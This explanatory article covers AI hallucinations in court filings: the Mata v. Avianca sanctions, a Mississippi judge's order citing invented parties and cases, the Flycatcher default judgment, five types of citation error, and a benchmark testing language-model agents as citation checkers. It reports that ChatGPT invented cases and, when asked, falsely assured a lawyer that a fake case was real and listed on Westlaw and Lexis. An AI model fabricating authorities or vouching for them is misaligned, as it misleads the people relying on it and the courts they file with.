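# AI hallucinations exposed by courts and liability rulings

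## Fabricated citations and the question of who notices them

A hallucination, which some writers call a confabulation, is a false statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces as fluently as a true one. A fabricated citation is a hallucinated reference to a court case, statute or publication that does not exist. Since 2023, many lawyers and many people representing themselves have included such citations in court papers, and judges have fined a number of them. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

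The best-known example reached a federal court in Manhattan on 1 March 2023. Roberto Mata, a passenger, was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart, and Avianca had asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. Mata's lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability for international flights. *Affirmation in Opposition* (LoDuca, 2023) cited Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) as authority.

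Every part of that citation is routine to an American lawyer. "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of the federal appeals courts. The volume is 925, the page is 1339, and the brackets contain the court (the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit) and the year. The filing follows this with a long quotation, which opens with the losing side's argument, refers to the real section of the Bankruptcy Code that halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and cites a real Supreme Court case. It then has a sentence that sounds like an ordinary appeals judge: "We see no reason why the same rule should not apply".

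The cited decision does not exist. ChatGPT made it up, and Steven Schwartz copied it into the filing he wrote for his colleague Peter LoDuca to sign. Volume 925 does have a page 1339, but Judge P. Kevin Castel found in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that the page belongs to J.D. v. Azar, a decision of a different appeals court. A reader can't tell this from the citation or the quoted passage without looking up the page.

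The invented opinion was less convincing at length. The lawyers later gave the court several pages of it, and Castel called its legal analysis gibberish. The opinion begins with a claim by Susan Varghese over a death, then moves on to a man named Anish Varghese whom an airline had refused to let board in Bangkok. Even so, Castel found that the fake opinions had traits "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions". He attached the Varghese opinion to his ruling with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian recalls that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, at first included the full text and added working links to its citations. Both companies replaced the text with an image within days.

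### How a model comes to cite a case

A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next word, or fragment of a word, to the text so far. Its training text includes many legal documents, so after a request for cases on a point of law, a likely continuation is a pair of party names, a volume number, an abbreviation and a page. The model can produce a plausible citation whether or not a matching case exists. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who has compiled court decisions on hallucinations since April 2023, told the news agency AFP that citations always follow the same format, which makes the template easy to fill, and that no lawyer knows every past case (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

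The program does not look up cases during this process unless someone has connected it to a database or a search engine. Schwartz told the court he had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". According to Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful “secondary tool”, judges told*, British judges have been warned that public chatbots do not draw their answers from authoritative databases.

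Connecting a model to a database helps, though less than one might expect. In an evaluation that Demir cites, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools with such a connection still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Retrieval can supply a real case, but the model can still misstate what the case decided. The result is a misrepresented authority, meaning a real source cited for something it does not say.

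Demir's experiment isolates this error. He took 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions, each with the description of a cited case blanked out, and asked models to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the excerpts, he replaced the right answer with a similar-sounding description of another case, making "none of these" the correct choice. Six text-generating models still picked a description in 38% to 86% of those excerpts. The test is artificial, since lawyers do not ask for research as multiple choice, and Demir ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings or with no reasoning. But the result resembles the errors found in court, where a real case is cited with a fluent description of a ruling it does not contain.

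Such errors are common in filings too. Of the 2,203 matters in Demir's count, 933 involve a real authority that does not support the point. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from Pennsylvania, where a defendant's lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a real 2007 decision, for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement. The decision does not address that subject. False quotations, which attribute to a real opinion words that do not appear in it, fall between fabricated and misrepresented cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records all three kinds of error in Mata v. Avianca alone, with ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

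### What a citation does in court

Courts in the United States, England, Canada and the other common-law countries decide disputes largely by following earlier decisions, and a ruling by a higher court binds the courts below it. A lawyer who argues that bankruptcy pauses a deadline therefore has to cite a court that held so. If Varghese had been real, it would not have bound Judge Castel in Manhattan, who sits under a different appeals court, but it would have given him a respectable reason to let Mata's claim go ahead. Liu and colleagues equate a fabricated citation with pointing to made-up law in order to win. Castel applied Rule 11, the federal rule under which anyone who signs a court paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. He reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law and provides no ground for changing it.

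A citation also gives the volume and page where anyone with access can read the decision. This makes a false citation far easier to expose than most false sentences from a chatbot, which don't refer to a source, but someone still has to look it up.

In litigation, several people have reason to check a citation. The lawyer who signs the filing has a duty to, and the opponent gains directly from showing that a case is missing or says something else. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) recounts that in Mercante v. Tarzia, a defamation suit in Brooklyn, the plaintiff pointed out signs of AI use in the other side's citations. The judge also has reason to check, as do the judge's law clerks, the lawyers who research points of law for the court. In Louisiana, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. himself caught seven quotations in one motion that either did not appear in the original rulings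 or misrepresented them, The Straits Times reported. Liu and colleagues describe how the work of checking shifts to the opponent and the court when the filer skips it, and they cite several courts that consider themselves and opposing counsel badly placed to do it.

Self-represented litigants usually do not have Westlaw, which costs money. *Judicial guidance on AI*, from Today's Family Lawyer, quotes guidance to British judges warning that such litigants "rarely have the skills independently to verify" what a chatbot gives them and may not know that it makes mistakes. A chatbot may be the only source of advice for some of them.

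Outside the courts, there is often no opposing party to check citations. Maguire's *What is an AI hallucination?* describes students at a university library trying to find books and articles that do not exist. Those students will discover the problem when they search, but a student who copies a reference into an essay without looking for the source may never learn that it is fabricated.

### Three tiers of detectability

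These differences suggest sorting the errors of language models by how they come to light.

Users can spot some errors just by reading the output, without any legal research. A brief in a New York case included the chatbot's line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Even an error this obvious can reach a judge if the lawyer does not review the filing. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that the lawyer whose typed signature was on the papers had let other people use his login to file documents he had not reviewed.

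Delayed detection, the middle tier, covers errors that the user misses but someone else later finds and traces to their source. Varghese is the standard case. In journalism, The Times corrected an article after learning that a remark it had attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. Willison (2026) reproduced the correction on his blog.

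Aggregate errors can be seen only by checking many outputs. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the results. They counted a citation as wrong if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. By that measure, the best version from mid-2024 got 1.23% of its citations wrong, while the later GPT-5.1 got 6.57% wrong. A lawyer who finds one false case in one brief cannot tell which of these error rates the model has.

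The grouping is an aid to analysis, and an error's group can change with the reader's expertise and tools. A specialist in aviation law might have questioned Varghese immediately, because an appeals ruling on that exact point would have been well known in the field. Liu and colleagues tested software by planting errors in real briefs and having GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, and it raised many false alarms. A lawyer who runs such a check before filing makes some delayed errors visible.

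Misrepresented cases are harder to notice than fabricated ones, because the citation is correct and a quick search confirms that the case exists. In Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue, a tax dispute, a self-represented litigant described one decision as holding the opposite of what it held. Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) concludes that such errors surface only when someone reads the opinion.

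An error in the middle tier may also never surface. Charlotin lists a case only where a court has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for suspect judicial decisions. His list therefore leaves out every false citation that no reader noticed, and every one that a judge noticed but did not mention. The UNC librarian found it "somewhat chilling" that the published cases include only those in which someone got caught and the court wrote about it.

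### The argument from the court cases

Many people who followed Mata v. Avianca expected the publicity to deter other lawyers from making the same mistake. The software developer Simon Willison thought the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", but he later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Liu and colleagues describe a prevailing view that the problem was temporary because models would improve and prominent court sanctions for misconduct would make people careful. The security expert Bruce Schneier has made a similar argument about companies. In a passage Willison quoted, Schneier wrote that if companies could blame faulty AI for harm they would otherwise have to answer for, the law would create "disastrous incentives for corporate misbehavior".

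Behind these expectations is an argument in four claims:

1. Ordinary users missed these errors. The people who put false citations into their filings took them for real ones.
2. Institutions found the errors and traced them. Opponents, clerks and judges went looking for the cases, failed to find them, and established who had filed them and often which program had produced them.
3. The finding put a cost on someone. Courts fined lawyers and ordered them to pay fees, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed.
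4. The cost reduces the behaviour. People who face a penalty, or hear of one, check their citations or stop relying on the chatbot.

The conclusion is that other AI failures will be corrected in the same way, provided their damage is delayed and can be traced to a particular output, to the person who used it and, where possible, to the model that produced it.

Each claim could be false independently of the others. In the first, "missed" covers more than one state of mind. Schwartz testified that he had searched for Varghese, could not find it and cited it anyway because he did not believe that ChatGPT could invent a case. Courts have documented the events in the second and third claims, at least where someone caught the error. The fourth claim is about cause and effect, and it conflates a person's failure to check with a model's production of false text. A fine on a lawyer directly affects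 only the failure to check. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on LoDuca, Schwartz and their firm, who had used ChatGPT, and none on OpenAI, which had developed it.

Anyone can check whether a citation is real, the opposing side benefits from checking, and a judge who learns of a false one can impose a penalty the same month. The conclusion about courts applies to other kinds of failure only to the extent that they share these features or have equivalent ones.

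## How a fabricated citation is found out

After two weeks, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases cited against them. Mata's lawyers took another ten weeks to admit that the missing cases came from ChatGPT. Castel's sanctions opinion gives the dates and much of the testimony, so readers can trace what led to the admission.

### Mata v. Avianca from brief to penalty

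Mata first sued in a New York state court, with Steven Schwartz as his lawyer. Avianca moved the case to federal court in February 2022. Schwartz was not admitted to practise there, so Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept doing the work. On 13 January 2023 Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the claim. Schwartz, who had spent his whole career in state courts, had to research how a bankruptcy affects a deadline in an aviation treaty. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and the service it used, Fastcase, gave it limited access to federal decisions, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before.

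He later gave the court the history of his prompts. He first told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the treaty's time limit, and got a general discussion that reached the conclusion he wanted without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings in federal cases, and for more cases. He worded all of these requests as if such decisions existed. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

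LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March. He had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers filed a five-page reply on 15 March, saying they could not locate most of the cases and that the few they had located did not support the points at issue. They listed the names of seven missing decisions in quotation marks, which hinted at fabrication without alleging it. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and testified that he assumed ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere, perhaps among unpublished decisions. Neither man withdrew the brief or explained it.

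The court then searched for the cases itself and could not find several of them. On 11 April the judge ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions within a week, and warned that he would otherwise dismiss the suit. The next day the judge added a ninth, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines. LoDuca got an extra week by writing that he was on holiday, when it was actually Schwartz who was away.

On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, or sworn statement, that Schwartz had written for him. He attached copies or extracts of every decision except Zicherman, which he said he could not locate. ChatGPT had generated six of the attached decisions. LoDuca cautioned that the texts might be incomplete because they included only what an unnamed "online database" made available.

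These texts gave the court far more to check than the bare citations had. An opinion names its judges, carries a docket number (the serial number a court gives each case) and refers to events outside the courtroom. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that Varghese was not a ruling of that court, and that nobody of that name had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. Its docket number belonged to an unrelated appeal. Another text, Miller v. United Airlines, mentions a bankruptcy petition by United in December 1992, but Castel found no public record of one from around that time. Petersen v. Iran Air confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent.

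On 4 May the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be penalized. Schwartz's affidavit of 25 May contained the first admission that the cases had come from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he asks ChatGPT whether Varghese is a real case, and it answers that it is and that Westlaw and Lexis have it. He said in the affidavit that this answer had misled him, but in June he said he had asked only after the judge's order made him suspicious, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion.

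After a hearing on 8 June, Castel ruled on 22 June that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed the $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge listed as a fake opinion's author. On the same day, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders.

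### What the discovery depended on

From 1 March the false citations were in a court file under LoDuca's signature, and he could not change them unnoticed. The court knew the prompts only because Schwartz had kept his chat history and handed it over. That record helps with attribution, because a false citation alone does not prove that anyone used a language model. People made such mistakes before ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues found more than ten errors in appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, including "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe and a volume number given as 216 instead of 276. They also mention a made-up citation that a federal court discussed in 2009.

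The court could also check the false citations against real cases. The fake Varghese opinion cites Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp. at 738 F.2d 1153, but Castel found Gibbs v. Maxwell House there. Finding a different case at the cited page is stronger evidence of fabrication than a search that finds nothing, because most databases have gaps.

Liu and colleagues measured how misleading those gaps can be. In their test, CourtListener, a free nonprofit collection of American opinions, returned nothing for 132 correct citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as a citation checker, wrongly flagged 65.9% of those as false, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25%. Fuller sources cost money. The official federal filing system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, which is generally complete for decisions after 2001.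 An Ontario tribunal could therefore describe checking a citation as "a simple search on CanLII", but an American court can't assume that a person without a lawyer can check one so easily.

Avianca had a strong reason to look for Varghese, since the case, if real, would have weakened its argument for dismissal. Its lawyers had to answer the brief anyway, which ordinarily includes reading the other side's cases. They never asked the court to make Mata's lawyers pay for the time. The one person on Mata's side who looked for Varghese kept quiet when he could not find it.

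Still, the reply achieved nothing by itself, because an opponent can report that a case is missing but has no power to make the filer explain. Mata's lawyers ignored the reply for almost four weeks, and could have continued to do so if the judge had ruled on the deadline without asking about the cases. They produced the texts because he threatened to end the suit, and confessed only after he raised the possibility of penalties.

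### When the false citation is in the judge's own order

All of this assumes that the judge checks the citations, but in Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch, the fabrications were in the judge's orders.

The case concerns House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal trial court in Jackson, issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the case proceeds. According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, the order listed 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the case file. It also stated,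 without evidence, that three colleges or universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

On 22 July, two days after the order, the state's lawyers asked the judge to clarify it. They had just lost, and they could see most of the errors without research because they knew who was suing them and had the text of the law. The judge took the order off the docket and replaced it, without explanation, with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. He refused a request to restore the original to the file. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on a court's power to correct clerical mistakes and pointed out that neither side had asked him to lift or modify the order.

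The corrected order still cited Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, 503 F.2d 422, as a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Virginia. The news site Mississippi Today searched for the case and reported that it either did not exist or had the wrong citation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, repeated the point on 30 July and added that the judge's chambers apparently had not responded. Within about a week of the corrected order, a journalist had made the same check as Avianca's lawyers, but had no power to order the judge to produce a copy of the case.

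In August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer than a restraining order, and the state appealed. The injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference, so the nonexistent case now supported a second ruling. In October he answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the July order, and that the draft had reached the docket before the usual review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" for the errors the state had identified.

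The appeal went to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports that the appeals panel told the lawyers to be ready to discuss reassigning the case to another judge, particularly because of the use of AI, at a hearing set for 31 August 2026. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes the panel as writing that the false citation in the corrected order came to light at oral argument. The court first took notice of it then, more than a year after the press had.

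On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different trial judge. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, which contains the orders. The challengers still had several weeks to ask for a rehearing before the law could take effect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

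The panel based its decision partly on the false material and partly on its view that the trial judge had got the law wrong. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces extracts in which the panel objects that the judge cut the invented facts from his first order without explaining why the order should stand without them. It is therefore hard to tell whether one nonexistent case in an otherwise sound ruling would have led to the same result.

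Most of the checks that exposed the citations in Mata were weaker here. The original order almost disappeared from the record. Robinson reports that the judge had removed it from public view, and that the panel called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion. The losing side spotted errors about itself in two days, but the false precedent, which took a search to expose, remained in force for over a year. Anyone could look for the case, but only a higher court could act on what they found, and an appeal is slow. In his letter, Wingate mentions one safeguard in his chambers, a citation-checking tool that contains AI and whose results his clerks verify.

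Other judges have had similar trouble. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and had drafted an order citing two nonexistent cases. In Payne v. State, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided in May 2026, false citations passed from a prosecutor to a judge. In the Québec case known as ARIH, an arbitrator (a private decision-maker who takes the place of a judge) failed to check citations properly, and a court annulled the award in April 2026.

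A judge who copies from one of the parties, as happened in the Georgia case, is no longer an independent check on what they file. Later readers also have less reason to doubt a citation once it appears in a court's ruling. Even people alert to fake citations can repeat them. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm in the sanctions proceedings listed three of the fake cases in their brief's table of authorities as though they were real, though they noticed and corrected the mistake themselves.

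### Five kinds of citation error

Most of these fabrications were discovered because nobody could find the cited case. Many false citations are harder to detect. Liu and colleagues at Princeton sorted the errors in real court filings into five types, which differ mainly in how closely a checker has to examine the source to find them.

A non-existent citation matches no case, so a search for the reference is enough to expose it. A self-represented plaintiff in a Nevada suit gave one such citation, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". A case-name mismatch attaches one case's name to another case's reference. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited Tinch v. Video Industrial Services at 2019 WL 1396975, a Westlaw number that belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob, a New York decision. Because the reference leads to a real decision, a checker has to compare the names as well as find the reference.

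A pincite is the page number that shows where the relevant passage is in a case. An incorrect pincite gives the wrong page within the right case. In the Princeton team's example, "830 F.3d at 514" becomes "830 F.3d at 511". To catch the error, a checker has to look up the cited page in a copy with the official page numbers.

A verbatim misquote is a false quotation from a real case. The plaintiff in Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software, a Colorado case, attributed the phrase "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" to the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in Chambers v. NASCO. The Court did not write those words, though they sound plausible. Anyone with the full text of a decision can find out whether a quotation is real by searching for it.

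The team calls misrepresenting a cited authority "content misrepresentation", as the Pennsylvania lawyer did with Blackwell v. Eskin. The team also made its own examples, including an altered passage that describes members of the US Parole Commission as acting under the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, where the original referred to a statute about the District of Columbia. The name, volume and page are all correct, so only someone who reads the decision and understands what it held can tell that the description is wrong.

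The fake Varghese opinion contains most of these errors. It cites several invented cases. It also cites Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, the name of a real Supreme Court decision, but the reference leads elsewhere. It quotes a real decision, El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng, for words on the Montreal Convention that do not appear in it. It relies on In re Rimstat for a point about bankruptcy, but Castel noted that the real Rimstat is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct.

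### How well software checks citations

Checking all this by hand takes time, so Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much of the work a language model could do. The benchmark, a standard set of test items with known answers, contains 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. The team planted errors of the five types in half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are statements by language models about what a case decided, taken from an earlier study. The team looked up each statement in Westlaw and found 42 correct.

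They tested five models on 390 of the texts. Each model ran as an agent, a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It could look up references in CourtListener, search the web, open opinions and search within them. It also kept a running list of the citations, quotations and holdings in the text, marking each as correct, false or undecided. It had at most 30 steps for each text.

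The scores need some explanation. Recall is the share of the real errors that the checker finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that turn out to be right. A checker that flagged every line would have perfect recall and be useless, so researchers usually report a combined figure, F1, which is high only if recall and precision are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

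The GPT-5 agent had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%. Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

precision = (F1 × recall) ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

The team's own results table gives a matching figure of 40.8%. If a set of texts contained 100 errors, the agent would find about 84 of them and raise about 207 alarms, of which more than 120 would be false.

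That may be acceptable to a lawyer checking a draft before filing it, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the alarms in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains far more errors than a typical brief.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but more of its alarms were correct (76.1%), for an F1 of 68.8%. For the same 100 errors, it would raise about 20 false alarms and miss 37 errors. Which tool is better depends on whether the user is more worried about missing errors or wasting time on false alarms.

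Without the search tools, GPT-5's recall fell sharply, to 58.2%. With them, it took an average of 15.3 steps per text. Half the texts contained no more than two case citations. It used all 30 steps on 29.5% of the texts, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that a larger allowance would help. But the agent often wasted steps by repeating searches that had already failed. The longest brief they collected has more than 1,000 citations.

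Recall varied a good deal between the five types of error.

| Type of error | Errors in the full benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.1% |
| Case-name mismatch | 189 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.1% |
| Incorrect pincite | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Verbatim misquote | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Content misrepresentation | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

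Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download and run, served as a comparison. It missed about half of the case-name mismatches and four in ten of the non-existent citations, which matters to people who cannot pay for a better model.

The low scores for pincites come partly from missing data. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, only Westlaw and Lexis have the official page numbers, so a human checker with a subscription would do much better. A wrong page is usually the least harmful of the five errors, because the case still exists and may still support the argument.

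For the first row, where the scores are perfect, the team planted citations to series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". ChatGPT's citation for Varghese is harder to dismiss at a glance because it pointed to a real series, volume and page. It is more like a case-name mismatch, and GPT-5 caught all of those too. To create misquotes, the team replaced one or two words with synonyms, which is subtler than the wholly invented sentence in Harris. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models may do better, but even they cannot confirm a page number from a source that lacks one.

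### Which errors come out

An invented case is easier to expose and harder to defend than other errors. An opponent who cannot find the case can say so in one sentence, as Avianca did. The judge can then demand a copy, and the filer must either admit that the case does not exist or make things worse by forging one.

The same demand does little to expose a misrepresented case, because the lawyer can hand over a real opinion and the dispute becomes one about what it means. Lawyers often have such disputes, and courts allow for them. Castel quoted an earlier ruling that "merely incorrect legal statements are not sanctionable" under the rule he applied. In his own case, he found that all but two of the real authorities in Mata's brief failed to support the points they were cited for, and one of those two supported its point only in part. He put this finding in a footnote and based the penalty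 on the fake opinions and on the lawyers' conduct after others had questioned those opinions.

GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misrepresentations in the test, which suggests that software could narrow the gap. But someone has to run the software and then read the opinions it flags, more than half of which are false alarms. The opponent will do that when a case seems to decide the dispute. A real case cited for a minor point in an unopposed motion may well never be read. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresentation the type of error most likely to distort the outcome of a case.

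## What courts do to those who file fabricated citations

Courts generally punish lawyers for signing papers full of authorities they never checked, not for using AI, and they punish them more harshly for hiding or repeating the error. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote that she had no objection to AI as such. She objected that a lawyer had knowingly used bad research methods, refused to verify the results and would not admit it afterwards. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that an Illinois court took the same view in December 2025, treating the lawyers' conduct after they had had time to find and disclose their errors as the most serious part of the case.

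### The powers of American federal courts

Federal judges mostly rely on Rule 11, the court's inherent power, and 28 U.S.C. § 1927 to sanction people who file fabricated citations. These differ in who can be sanctioned and in what the judge must find about that person's state of mind.

Rule 11 covers lawyers and self-represented litigants alike. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that its contents are based on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which is an objective test. A lawyer who sincerely believed a fake case was real has still broken the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up. An opponent who asks for sanctions under the rule must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the filing. The filer doesn't get those 21 days when a judge acts without such a request, so the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, requires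 the judge to find subjective bad faith. In either case, the penalty may not exceed what is enough to deter the filer and others in the same position.

A judge can find bad faith without proof that the lawyer knew a case was fake. Failla lists several grounds, including knowingly lying, claiming knowledge the lawyer lacks, and conscious avoidance, which means being aware that something is highly likely to be true and deliberately not finding out. Conscious avoidance suits chatbot cases well because most lawyers have by now heard that chatbots invent cases, though some still deny knowing this. The partner who drafted the Illinois filing told the court she knew that AI could hallucinate but did not understand that it could produce fake case law.

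Inherent power is a court's authority over its own proceedings, which it has without any statute. A federal judge can use it to sanction a lawyer or party who has acted in bad faith, vexatiously, wantonly or for oppressive reasons. It covers conduct that Rule 11 does not, such as evasive answers at a hearing, and it allows a judge to end the case.

Under Section 1927, a lawyer who "unreasonably and vexatiously" multiplies the proceedings has to pay the resulting extra costs and fees personally. The Second Circuit requires bad faith here as well, though some other appeals courts accept recklessness.

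Jae Lee, a lawyer, was appealing the dismissal of her client's medical malpractice suit. Bloomberg Government's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case* reports that she had trouble finding a relevant case and turned to ChatGPT, which gave her the nonexistent Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Services. In Park v. Kim, on 30 January 2024, the Second Circuit held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist and are valid. The judges wrote, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, that they could think of no other way to make sure that an argument rests on existing law.

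The duty to read a case before citing it guards against misrepresented authorities as well as invented ones, because a lawyer who reads the case will usually notice if its holding differs from what the brief claims. Running a brief through citation-checking software therefore does not satisfy this duty.

The court referred Lee to its Grievance Panel. The panel could pass the matter to a committee with the power to end her right to practise before that court, the law blog Internet Cases explains. Her client lost the appeal for a different reason: persistent and knowing violation of orders to disclose evidence, according to Justia's *Park v. Kim* (2024). Some trial courts had by then adopted special rules on AI. The Second Circuit considered such a rule unnecessary because Rule 11 already covers the conduct, as NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Second Circuit indicates that Rule 11 covers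 relying on generative AI* notes.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The Flycatcher case shows these powers at their most severe. Flycatcher, a toy company, sued more than a dozen companies and individuals in the federal trial court in Manhattan for trademark infringement and for encouraging the sale of stolen goods. On 20 June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for the defendant Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims.

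Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, Top Experience Company, emailed Feldman. He listed at least thirteen cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the quoted words. MacMull's client also wanted the suit dismissed, so he had little tactical reason to attack the brief. He told Feldman that professional ethics would oblige him to report the brief unless Feldman withdrew it. Feldman replied that he could no longer afford the database he had once used. He asked MacMull to check a new draft, and on 24 June he claimed that he had already told the court about the problem. He had not, and MacMull wrote to the judge on 26 June.

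Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. He responded a day late, and included a long quotation from *Fahrenheit 451* and a passage on the scribes in the libraries of Ashurbanipal, an Assyrian king. He argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, and supported this with a quotation that does not appear in *Mata*. Failla searched for the words on Google and found them in a law firm's article about the case. Feldman also promised to use "database reconciliation procedures" in the future, and Failla replied that most lawyers call this legal research. She refused to let him replace the original brief and summoned him to a hearing.

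Two weeks before the hearing, Feldman submitted another brief, which cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC" on a New York consumer law. One of the two references he gave for the case leads to a criminal appeal, and the other to a dispute over a pet shop rule. He had meant a real New York decision with Himmelstein in its name, which he and the other lawyers had already cited correctly in the same suit. In his defence, he sent the judge a screenshot of a third Himmelstein case, which has a different reference and concerns credit reporting.

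On 22 August Feldman testified under oath that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. When Failla remarked that a quarter of his cases were nonexistent, he corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60. He suggested that the checking software had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him and found that AI had invented the cases. She added that his version would not have helped him, because it meant he had cited cases without reading them.

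In her decision of 5 February 2026, she found that Feldman knew his methods would produce false citations or was aware of a high probability that they would. Judges in her court weigh five factors before ending a case as a punishment: intentional bad faith, harm to the other side, a pattern of misconduct, whether the offender corrected the misconduct, and the likelihood of further misconduct. She found all five against him and gave most weight to the pattern. He had kept filing false citations after explicit warnings even though, as he admitted, he could use Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association's library.

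Failla struck Affable's papers and entered a default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a ruling on whether it had infringed a trademark. She postponed deciding damages until the claims against the remaining defendants are resolved.

She also allowed MacMull to claim his fees from Feldman, and decided the amount on 9 October 2026. National Law Review (2026) reports that MacMull asked for $43,086.59, at $575 an hour. Feldman argued that the work was unnecessary. Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report such citations, and that MacMull had saved her a good deal of time. She cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. That left $38,877.59, payable within 30 days. The size of the cut implies that MacMull billed about 73 hours.

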